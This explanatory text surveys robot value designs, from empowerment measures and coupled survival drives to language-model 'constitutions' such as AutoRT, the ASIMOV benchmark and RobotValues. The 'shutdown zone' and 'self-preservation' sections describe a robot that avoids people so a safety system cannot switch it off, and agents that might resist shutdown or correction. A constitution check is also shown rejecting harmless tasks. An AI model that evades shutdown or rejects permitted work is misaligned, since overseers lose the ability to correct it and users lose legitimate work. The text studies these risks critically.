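The simulated agents with full empathy knew their partner's exact energy, but a robot cannot directly access a person's internal state. In their last experiment, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor first learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions. It then applied the same method to the partner's expressions.

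They tested this in the row of five positions, with a trained decoder and with one that kept its random starting values. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average. Where there are two figures, each is for a different way of showing the possessor the partner's expression.

| Possessor's empathy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
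| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

Training the decoder clearly helped the agents with full empathy. For those with affective empathy, the results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained decoder to help at all, and they call for more analysis.

The method worked because both agents' facial expressions showed their energy levels in exactly the same way, which isn't true of a robot and a person. The hull washer has no face that droops when its battery is low, so it can't learn what a tired face means by observing itself. Even people who share a physiology can misread each other, as caregivers of people with Parkinson's sometimes do. A robot would need data about people in general and its partner in particular, and it should probably also ask its partner.

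### How empowerment is measured

A robot could instead protect what its partner is able to do, without working out how the partner feels. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents. If *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent senses afterwards, then

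empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

*I* is the mutual information, the number of bits the actions provide about the later sensation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

Without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Suppose the partner in the boatyard can reach 8 places in the next minute. Since 2³ = 8, the partner has 3 bits of empowerment. If the robot parks across the gangway and leaves only 2 places within reach, the partner has 1 bit. If the partner can't leave the spot, only 1 outcome is possible and empowerment is zero.

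Because the measure is logarithmic, halving the number of places the partner can reach always lowers it by one bit. The robot loses as much by cutting that number from 2 to 1 as by cutting it from 8 to 4, so it has a strong reason not to take away someone's last alternative. Randomness also lowers the measure. If a gate opens or stays shut at random whichever button the partner presses, the buttons add nothing to it.

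Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot look after three quantities of this kind. They compare each with one of Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves:

- **Human empowerment** is the influence of the person's actions on what the person senses. A robot that keeps it high avoids injuring or obstructing people and removes things that would.
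- **Human-to-robot transfer empowerment** is the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses. A robot that keeps it high stays where the person can affect it and reacts to the person predictably, so the person can learn to direct it.
- **Robot empowerment** is the influence of the robot's actions on what the robot senses. A robot that keeps it high avoids damage and dead ends.

They don't claim this is a complete ethics, and they treat the three quantities as secondary to the robot's main job. An advantage is that the robot doesn't need a definition of "harm", because a broken leg, a locked door and a robot in the gangway all reduce the number of places a person can reach. But the robot does need to recognise the person and predict what they could do and sense.

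### Lasers, corridors and a shutdown zone

Salge and Polani illustrate the three quantities with simple simulations. In one, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. When the person is close enough to cross, human empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, which gives the robot a reason to stand there. Human empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position doesn't affect human empowerment.

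The robot's own empowerment can instead give it a reason to keep away from people. In a second simulation, a safety system switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to a person. A robot that has been switched off can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero near a person. With a better prediction of where the person will walk, the robot can stay closer, on the side the person is walking away from.

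Transfer empowerment counteracts this. It is slightly higher at the edge of the shutdown zone, because a person there can stop the robot by taking a step. In another version, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever the robot has a clear view of the person, even at a distance. Salge and Polani note that control over a shared quantity, such as the robot's position, is limited, so the person can only gain control that the robot loses. They therefore prefer to increase the person's influence on the robot rather than the robot's influence on the person.

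In a computer game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, a companion character used a weighted sum of similar quantities. When two enemies threatened it and the player, it first escaped its own death, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself. The companion did not follow the player into a narrow corridor when it maintained only its own empowerment, but it did once its influence on the player was added. It also avoided standing in front of the player, who could shoot it, until the designers had it assume that the player meant it no harm.

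Only one of these examples, from 2013, used a physical robot. The robot followed a person around a room while avoiding tight passages that would restrict its movement. It protected its own empowerment, not the person's, and its designers had separately programmed it to follow the person. The examples therefore show that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in small simulated worlds, but they don't show whether it would do so with real people.

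The worlds are small partly because of the amount of computation required. If a person can do 5 things at each step, there are 125 possible sequences over 3 steps and nearly 10 million over 10. The game companion looked only 2 steps ahead. Faster approximations exist, but a robot that predicts only a few seconds ahead will miss harm that takes longer to appear. Salge and Polani acknowledge this and mention environmental laws, which restrict what people can do now in order to prevent damage later.

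### From reachable places to human power

People usually care about reaching particular goals, which a count of distinguishable outcomes doesn't capture. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore base their measure of human power on goals. For every goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. It then raises each estimate to a power (they suggest 2), adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm.

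Someone who can achieve 8 different goals for certain still has 3 bits. If fog halves the chance of success for each goal, the sum is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so the person has 1 bit, the same as someone who can achieve two goals for certain. Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends on a model of how people actually behave. Suppose the quay has a ladder that the partner doesn't know about. Klyubin's measure counts the places the ladder leads to, but Heitzig and Potham's doesn't until the partner is likely to use it. A robot that follows Heitzig and Potham's measure therefore has a reason to tell the partner about the ladder.

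They also combine the power of several people in a way that gives more weight to those who have little. If *I* is each person's power in bits, one version of their formula is

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2⁻ᴵ

The result is about 0.68 for two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, and 1 for two people with 2 bits each. The robot would therefore prefer to leave each partner 4 places to go than to leave one of them 8 and the other 2.

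Unlike a robot in an assistance game, this one doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would still follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because these all help keep people's options open. They prove which formulas satisfy their requirements and analyse some simplified situations, but leave experiments to a companion paper.

### Does vulnerability lead to care?

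Damasio and Polani, who come from the two lines of research, are both co-authors of a paper that combines them. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a vulnerable machine could come to care for others without a designer adding the partner's needs. Their argument has four steps:

1. A physical robot is part of the world, so events can damage its sensors, motors and decision-making. Unless it does something about this, it will end up in a state from which it can't recover.
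2. Nobody can predict every threat, so the best way to keep going for a long time is to keep many options open. In other words, the robot should maximise its empowerment.
3. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, and cooperation often creates more options than conflict. It is therefore useful to keep others able to act.
4. The boundary between the robot and its surroundings isn't fixed. If other agents are reliable and coordinate well with the robot, it may start to model them as part of itself and protect their options as it does its own.

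They report no experiment of their own. As evidence for care, they cite the simulations of coupled agents, where helping appeared only after the designers had included the partner's need in the possessor's drive. They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a pet could move around more. Its designers had not told it to help, but they had made it maximise the variety of a set of states that included the pet's. Both examples support the claim that a robot will help if its motivation includes another agent. Neither shows that vulnerability alone produces care, and the injured agents in the field are some evidence that it doesn't.

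The third step depends on the partner being useful. A hull-washing robot needs somebody to set up the barrier and repair its pump, so it has a reason to keep that person healthy, but none to protect a retired boatbuilder who sits on the quay. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such care may begin as a means to an end, and rely on the fourth step to go further. But a robot that extends its "self" to reliable partners could leave out unpredictable people, such as small children or patients with dementia, who often need the most care.

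Combining the two motives also removes an advantage of homeostasis, which is that the robot can stop once it reaches its target, such as a battery level of 80%. Empowerment has no such target, so a robot that maximises its options in order to keep its battery at 80% is again pursuing something without limit.

To study these questions, Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which sensors wear out, joints fail, and low energy reduces a robot's strength or computing speed. Researchers could then increase the agents' vulnerability step by step, leave their drives uncoupled, and see whether they start to help each other.

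### EcoBot and dependence on the environment

They similarly argue that a robot whose existence depends on its environment has a reason to look after it. The EcoBots, which Chris Melhuish, Ioannis Ieropoulos and John Greenman developed in Bristol, depend on their environment more directly than most robots. They run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that form a current.

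EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, ran for days on eight dead flies, one in each fuel cell. The cells produced so little power that the robot had to store it up, move a couple of centimetres towards a light, send a temperature reading and wait again. EcoBot-III, from 2010, had 48 cells and an artificial gut. It took in its own food and water and expelled the waste.

A robot can need its environment without valuing it. A value has to influence which action the robot chooses. EcoBot-II moved when it had stored enough energy, and it had no part that compared a cleaner world with a dirtier one. It depended on its environment in much the same way that a petrol lawn mower depends on oil wells.

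If the robot were given an energy drive, it would look for places to feed and so would favour organic waste. A hull washer that ran on harbour sludge would usefully remove some of it, but a clean harbour would leave the robot without power. If it could plan far enough ahead, it would have a reason to leave some sludge for later, or to let method A wash more of it into the water. Depending on a resource doesn't guarantee caring for it, since herders who overgraze their shared pasture also depend on the grass.

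The robot also depends on its environment only in ways that affect the fuel cell. Many toxic substances would kill the bacteria, so the robot would have a reason to avoid those, but no reason to protect gulls or mussels. The designer would have to add concern for these animals separately, just as for a robot with an ordinary battery.

Fuel cells can still be useful as pollution sensors. Within limits, their current rises with the amount of digestible matter in the water, and researchers have used them to detect pollution much faster than the five-day laboratory test does. A hull washer could feed the sensor's reading into its water drive, which would supply the preference for clean water.

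### When self-preservation competes with people

A robot that preserves itself may leave someone else worse off, and coupling its motivation to a partner's state doesn't remove this conflict. In the food-sharing game, the partner's need counted half as much as the possessor's. When both were Low, eating lowered the possessor's drive by 2.95 and passing the food lowered it by 1.47, so the possessor had a reason to eat first.

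The designer can change this with a larger weight. With a weight of 2, passing the food lowers the drive by 5.9, and the partner eats first. A much larger weight makes sense when the partner is a person, because a company can replace a robot but not a person. But then the robot's concern for the person comes almost entirely from the designer's choice of weight, and very little from the robot having its own body to protect. The weight is also useful in a robot with no survival needs.

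Being switched off is a more serious problem, because a robot that is off can't pursue any goal. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the robot had a reason to stay away from people because a safety system would switch it off near them. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that self-preserving agents might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may be easier to correct because it shares people's priorities.

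The reply compares self-preserving robots with only one alternative, but a designer can also build a robot that recharges when its battery is low and gives no weight to staying switched on. Robots that share people's vulnerability won't necessarily cooperate with them, since people who need the same food sometimes fight over it. Until somebody shows that vulnerable robots accept correction more readily, the case for making the stop button a hard constraint still holds.

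### When more options are worse

More options are not always good for a person either. If the laser beam is there to keep people away from a dangerous machine, a robot that stands in it defeats a safety device. Opening the gate to the water gives a toddler on the quay another place to go, but the toddler could drown there. Someone trying to stop drinking may not want the robot to bring wine within reach. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same difficulty, because it counts possible goals whether or not they are good.

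Looking further ahead solves part of the problem. If the robot predicts that the toddler will fall in, it also predicts that the toddler will soon have no options left. But Klyubin's measure depends on what a person could do, so it treats the open gate as an opportunity that the toddler is free not to take. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent at the top of a cliff may prefer to have the option of jumping but won't use it, whereas a toddler might go through the gate. A measure based on how people actually behave, like Heitzig and Potham's, handles this case better, provided its model of toddlers is right.

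Counting a partner's options protects the partner from an overprotective robot. A robot that minimised only the risk of injury might lock its partner in a shed, which would reduce the partner's empowerment to zero. For a competent adult, a robot that preserves options and warns about dangers is probably better than one that decides what is safe enough. The option-preserving robot is less suitable for people who rely on others to limit their options, so the designer has to give the robot a way to distinguish them from competent adults.

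Neither measure protects the harbour much. Method A takes the least time and leaves the partner free, so it may give people the most options over the next hour. Dirty water reduces their options only later, when they can no longer swim or fish. Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to lead to sustainable use of resources because it includes people's long-term power. But the objective counts the death of a fish only if some person loses an option as a result.

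### Whether a simulated need is a feeling

Critics can also object that a variable labeled "hunger" is not the feeling of hunger. A thermostat acts when the temperature departs from its target, but few people think it feels cold. The NAO's thirst was likewise a variable that someone could have reset from a keyboard. If caring requires feeling, none of the robots in these experiments cares about anyone.

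Man and Damasio write that, under certain conditions, a machine with something like homeostasis might acquire a means of evaluating its behaviour "akin to" feeling, and that such machines would be a way to investigate what feeling is. Engineers can set aside the question of whether these machines feel anything. The coupled agents kept each other alive whether or not they had feelings, and the hull washer would likewise spare an exhausted partner.

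This is enough for choosing actions, but it doesn't determine how the robot should present itself. A robot that displays distress when its partner is tired may lead people to trust it more than its sensors justify. They may also feel obliged to look after it, and an eldercare resident who stays up late to keep a robot company is worse off. The designer can keep the drive without making the robot display distress.

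If machines like this came to feel something, their vulnerability would become a moral problem of its own. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. Letting a NAO run out of simulated water every few minutes is harmless if nothing in the robot suffers, but if it did suffer, the experimenters would have to justify each run. A designer who wanted a robot to care for people would also have a good reason to look for a method that didn't depend on the robot being able to suffer.

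## Written principles for robots run by language models

Most of the designs so far turn a value into a number, such as a weight, a penalty or a drive. A robot constitution instead states values in ordinary sentences, such as "I should recycle materials whenever possible". A language model uses these principles when it plans or judges the robot's actions. The designer no longer has to set these numbers, but has to rely on the language model to interpret each principle correctly in a particular situation.

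Robots of this kind usually combine two models. A planner, a large language model that can often also take in images, breaks a request such as "wash the hull" into steps. A vision-language-action model then turns each step and the camera images into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, divides the work this way. Older hybrid architectures also put a slow planner above a fast controller.

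A designer can use a constitution at three points. The first is in the planner's instructions, so that the planner proposes suitable steps. The second is in a separate judging step, which compares each proposal with the constitution. The third is in training, through a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and the results become training data.

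### AutoRT's constitution

Google DeepMind used the first two methods in AutoRT, a system that collected training data with a fleet of robots. According to Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings over seven months. Each attempt went through these steps:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, described the scene and listed five objects in it.
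2. A language model proposed tasks with those objects. Its instructions included the constitution.
3. A language model that also had the constitution in its instructions checked each task. It either rejected the task or assigned it to a method of control.
4. The system picked an accepted task at random. A person then operated the robot remotely, or the robot used a fixed program for picking things up or RT-2, an early vision-language-action model.

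The constitution began with general rules adapted from Asimov's laws. Safety rules discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment. Other rules specified that the robot had only one arm and could not lift heavy things. An optional last rule required the robot to follow a person's request, such as to collect gardening tasks. With a request like this, 61% of the proposed tasks were relevant, compared with 28% without one.

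To test the constitution, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They counted a task as suitable if it was safe and feasible.

| Steps that used the constitution | Tasks left after checking | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34 | 5 (15%) |
| Checking only | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Proposing only | 39 | 26 (67%) |
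| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) |

The text clearly changed what the robots would have attempted, although five scenes are a small sample. When both steps used the constitution, the check removed 10 of the 15 unsuitable proposals, but it also removed 10 suitable ones. Losing suitable tasks hardly matters for a robot that collects data and can pick another, but a hull washer that rejected so many harmless jobs would be much less useful.

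The check was weaker in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable. The check caught 17 of them, and the people operating the robots refused the other 14. Ahn and colleagues conclude that a language model may not follow its prompt, so people still have to supervise the robots.

### Generating principles from images

AutoRT's designers wrote its constitution by hand, and people who write rules that way forget things, such as the mussels on a quay wall. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write the rules instead.

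The process started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, taken from videos that robots and people had recorded. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then described several situations that would fit the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler. Gemini then wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

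This produced far more rules than a robot could use. Sermanet and colleagues reduced them by picking some at random, having a model summarise them by theme, or having a model consider them one at a time and add a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

They also used a language model to amend the rules. The model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For instance, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

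Amending the rules made them more general but also much longer. Ten rounds of amendment lengthened a constitution of 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to about 298,000, or roughly 50,000 words. Few people would read all of it, which weakens one of the main arguments for written principles, that people can inspect them.

The researchers also drew test questions, but no rules, from reports of 338,265 injuries from US hospital emergency departments. In one question, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model must classify forgetting the guard as undesirable or not. The injury questions, the edited pictures and a set of ethical dilemmas make up the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model's answers match people's.

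### Agreement with human judgments

Sermanet and colleagues collected 1,140 human verdicts and compared 339 constitutions, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each test twice, the second time telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow the constitution strictly. This "inverted" run shows how much of the guidance comes from the constitution and how much from the model's own judgment.

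| Constitution | Normal | Inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is the 84.3% in the last row. But a robot in normal use would not be instructed to invert its judgment, and in the normal run the same constitution improved agreement by only about 4 percentage points. Even this comparison is uneven, because the model with no constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question than whether it violates a given text. The best of 339 constitutions also probably looks slightly better than it is.

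In the normal run, the 32 generated rules did worse than no constitution until the researchers amended them. Amending Asimov's laws ten times lowered their average from 75.1% to 67.7%. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in the normal run, probably because the model already had a good concept of harm.

The inverted run gives a better reason to write specific rules. A model with poor judgment can still apply a rule against leaving a fenced area, because the rule hardly depends on anyone's idea of good and bad. Likewise, "let in no more than 2 litres per hull" requires less judgment than "respect the harbour".

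Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. Newer models may need less help to recognise obvious dangers, but they may still need help when people disagree about what the robot should do.

### Household dilemmas in RobotValues

Robots often have to choose between two good actions. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives the example of a robot that finds spilled water in a hallway and a woman crying against the wall. It can mop the floor before anyone slips, or it can comfort her. The paper's benchmark contains 8,707 such scenes, with about seven possible actions for each.

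Han and colleagues built their 8,000 scenes with language models. To vary the scenes, they started each one from a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and added a room and a time of day. A language model then wrote a situation in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do.

Next, a model proposed one action for each of 17 values. These came from the HRI value compass, which includes agency and dignity, and from a list of ten norms for household robots:

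- safety
- consideration for feelings
- privacy
- security of sensitive information
- efficiency
- compliance with social rules
- obedience to the owner's commands
- accommodation of people's behaviour
- honesty
- loyalty to the owner's interests

A model also described how each person in the scene would react to each action, and another step used these reactions to determine which value the action favoured. Finally, an image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view. The robot also receives a short text about its task and the situation, because a picture alone can be misleading. For example, a picture of someone turning off a light may not show whether they want to save energy or help a baby sleep.

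Language models and one of the researchers removed faulty scenes, leaving 8,707 of the original 16,000. The researcher looked at about 10,000 pictures in roughly 30 hours, or about 11 seconds each. That is enough time to notice a third arm but not to check whether the reactions are realistic. The labels therefore reflect what language models expect people to value.

### What the models chose

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that robotics researchers use, from the Qwen, Cosmos-Reason, Molmo, RoboBrain, InternVL and RLDX families. Most have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, which is small for such models. The researchers could not run the full test on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robot planning, because of its cost and usage limits.

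They first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action, five times per scene and with the actions in a different order each time. They then calculated a strength *w* for each value, so that the probability of choosing value *i* over value *j* is

*w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, for example, the model would choose safety over privacy 75% of the time. Across the models, safety and accommodation scored consistently high, while privacy and information security scored low. A robot with these preferences might enter a bathroom to check on someone who would rather be alone.

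In the second test, Han and colleagues told the models which value to favour. When this matched a model's default choice, the model picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, the model was correct only 13% to 25% of the time. Picking at random would have been correct about 20% of the time, and only InternVL3-8B did clearly better.

Some of these mistakes happened because the models did not recognise which value an action favoured. But even when they recognised it, they followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. This is a serious problem for a robot constitution, because a small model may ignore principles meant to change its behaviour, and principles that match what it would do anyway add little.

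Training worked much better. Han and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on part of the benchmark and tested it on other scenes. When the instruction conflicted with the model's default choice, its accuracy rose from 18% to 78%. On a different test, in which the model had to choose written answers that expressed a given value, accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. A manufacturer could therefore train a planner to follow value instructions, but should test it on situations unlike those in the training data.

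### Where environmental values appear

None of the 17 values in RobotValues is environmental. Han and colleagues also sorted its actions by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, one of which, universalism, covers the welfare of all people and of nature. Only 1.8% of the actions fell under universalism, and some of those may concern only people.

The method also makes such values hard to find. Only people and the robot can count as affected by a decision, so the model records no reaction for a cat or a houseplant. An action that protects the plant gets an environmental label only if somebody in the scene cares about the plant for its own sake. The same would apply to an action that protects fish in a harbour.

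One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated, which is 306 lines long, has a section on environmental responsibility. It tells the robot to dispose of waste properly, recycle when possible, care for plants and not destroy them. Nobody had specifically asked for environmental rules, so starting from pictures can produce principles that a designer might forget.

But the rules are vague about the environment beyond houseplants. Under "Dispose of waste properly", it is unclear whether a hull washer may discharge 1 litre of dirty water per hull. Its planner might interpret the rule as a ban on any discharge, which rules out all three methods, or as a rule about rubbish bins. The yard would have to add its own limit.

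### What users expect from a value-aware robot

In *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme asked 17 volunteers from northern Italy, aged 15 to 29, to design a household robot that understands human values. The volunteers came up with 12 designs. Most had rules that the robot could not break, such as not harming people. Nine had an administrator or owner whom the robot would obey if orders conflicted.

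The volunteers' biggest worry was that the robot would break its rules and hurt someone, followed by privacy. They wanted the robot to process data at home and not send it to outside companies. The models in RobotValues tend to give privacy low priority, so they may disappoint users like these.

The volunteers did not raise the environment as a concern. This is weak evidence about what people want, because the group was small and young, and the researchers had introduced the topic with examples about secrets and noise. Starting with an environmental example, such as a robot that pours paint down the drain, might have led the volunteers to design something different.

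One participant suggested that the robot ask for reasons when orders conflict. For example, if one person tells it to clear the table and another tells it not to, the second might explain that he wants another glass of water, and the robot can then decide whom to obey. Language models are well suited to such conversations but much less suited to enforcing rules that a robot must never break, since AutoRT's check let unsuitable tasks through even when its instructions included the constitution.

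### From a correct judgment to a good action

The ASIMOV benchmark and RobotValues both test answers to questions, without any robot moving. A correct answer can still lead to a bad result in at least three ways.

The first is perception. AutoRT's planner received a written description of the scene, so a rule about animals could not protect an animal that the description left out. Suppose a model's description of the quay mentions the mussels 90% of the time, and when it does, the check rejects 85% of the tasks that would damage them. The robot then spares the mussels about 77% of the time. Planners that receive the image directly avoid this step, but they can also miss things. Sermanet and colleagues found that models could answer many of the team's automatically generated questions without the image, so the team collected a second set of questions that require it.

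A robot's movements can also fail. In AutoRT, RT-2 succeeded in 4.7% of its 936 attempts, while people operating the robots succeeded in 82% of theirs. Newer vision-language-action models are more capable, but one could still knock over the barrier after the planner had correctly chosen method C.

A constitution usually applies to instructions, not to the movements that follow. The instruction "Wash the keel" passes because it violates no principle. The language model may not process the scene again until the step is over, which is too late to stop a water jet that glances off the keel.

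### Safety layers beneath the language model

Designers therefore add other protections outside the language model. AutoRT's robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too high. A human supervisor also kept every active robot in sight and had a physical switch to turn it off.

Later systems follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics models, from March 2025, can work with conventional controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a mobile robot stable. The company said Gemini Robotics 1.5 reasons about safety before acting and, when necessary, triggers systems on the robot such as collision avoidance.

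These layers protect people and objects near the robot but would not protect the harbour, because dirty water puts no unusual force on the robot's joints. If the planner does not follow the principle about waste, no lower layer will stop the spill unless the designer adds something like a sensor in the water that closes a valve.

Sermanet and colleagues propose another layer, a "safety brain" physically separate from the planner and with its own constitution. It would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, much as Arkin's governor checks proposed actions, but its rules would be written in ordinary sentences instead of logical formulas. They tested only the check, on instructions for a self-driving car, and left the rest of the system for future work. Separation would help if somebody tampered with the planner, but it would help less if the planner and the safety brain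 misread the scene in the same way.

Attackers can also trick a language model into ignoring its principles, which is another reason to have limits that do not depend on one.

### When principles are vague or conflict

Even without an attacker, a model can apply a principle in unintended ways. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution was shown a kitchen table over a video call. It allowed cutting a banana with a knife but forbade cutting a hand with it. In other trials, it forbade cutting a banana because bananas are fragile, and forbade cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana ruling a failure of common sense, but not the egg ruling, because some people object to eating animals.

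Principles can also contradict each other. One generated constitution requires the robot to deal with potential problems in its work and to obtain consent before performing any action. Suppose the hull washer detects toxic paint flaking into the harbour at night, while the manager is asleep. The first principle favours putting up a barrier at once, but the second favours waiting until morning to ask the manager.

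A robot with only a list of prohibitions might stand still in such a case, but a language model can consider both principles and decide that consent matters less when the harm is urgent. However, nobody can see how much weight it gives to each principle. In Albus's RCS, a designer can look up how many minutes of work a litre of dirty water is worth, but in a language model this number is not written down anywhere.

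A designer could still estimate *w* by having the planner choose between methods A and C in several hundred imaginary jobs with different times and spills. If the planner usually chooses the cleaner method only when it adds less than 4 minutes for each litre saved, it behaves as if *w* were about 4. It would also be useful to know whether the estimate changes with the wording of the question.

### Is a sentence part of the architecture?

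People can edit a written principle in seconds, whereas changing a reward function means retraining the robot, and changing its body may mean rebuilding it. Quick edits are useful when workplaces need different rules. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be unreasonable in most offices but might suit a hospital. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people edit each constitution for the robot's workplace.

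The same ease of editing makes the value less secure. A manager in a hurry could delete the line about waste, and the robot would look the same afterward. Sermanet and colleagues suggest regularly comparing the text with an official copy. This would detect the deletion, but it would also hinder the local editing they recommend.

A principle's effect also depends on the language model it is given to. On the hospital injury questions, Asimov's laws raised agreement with people from 90.6% to 92.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, but lowered it from 89.7% to 87.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a manufacturer that replaces the language model in its robots should test them again, even if the constitution stays the same.

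The text's effect also depends on where the designer uses it. In the planner's instructions, it influences which actions the robot considers, so it can lead the robot to suggest a barrier that nobody mentioned. In a judging step, it works like a governor and can only reject what the planner proposes. If the designer uses it in training, it becomes part of the model's parameters, where nobody can read or delete it, and editing the original document no longer has any effect.

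A sentence is part of the architecture only if removing it would change the robot's choices. AutoRT's constitution as a whole passes this test, because the share of suitable tasks rose from 15% to 83% when both steps used it. A yard could test the line about waste the same way, by running the same jobs with and without it. If the planner picks the same method both times, the line has no effect. The planner may already favour clean water and pick method C, which makes the line redundant, or it may pick A despite the line.
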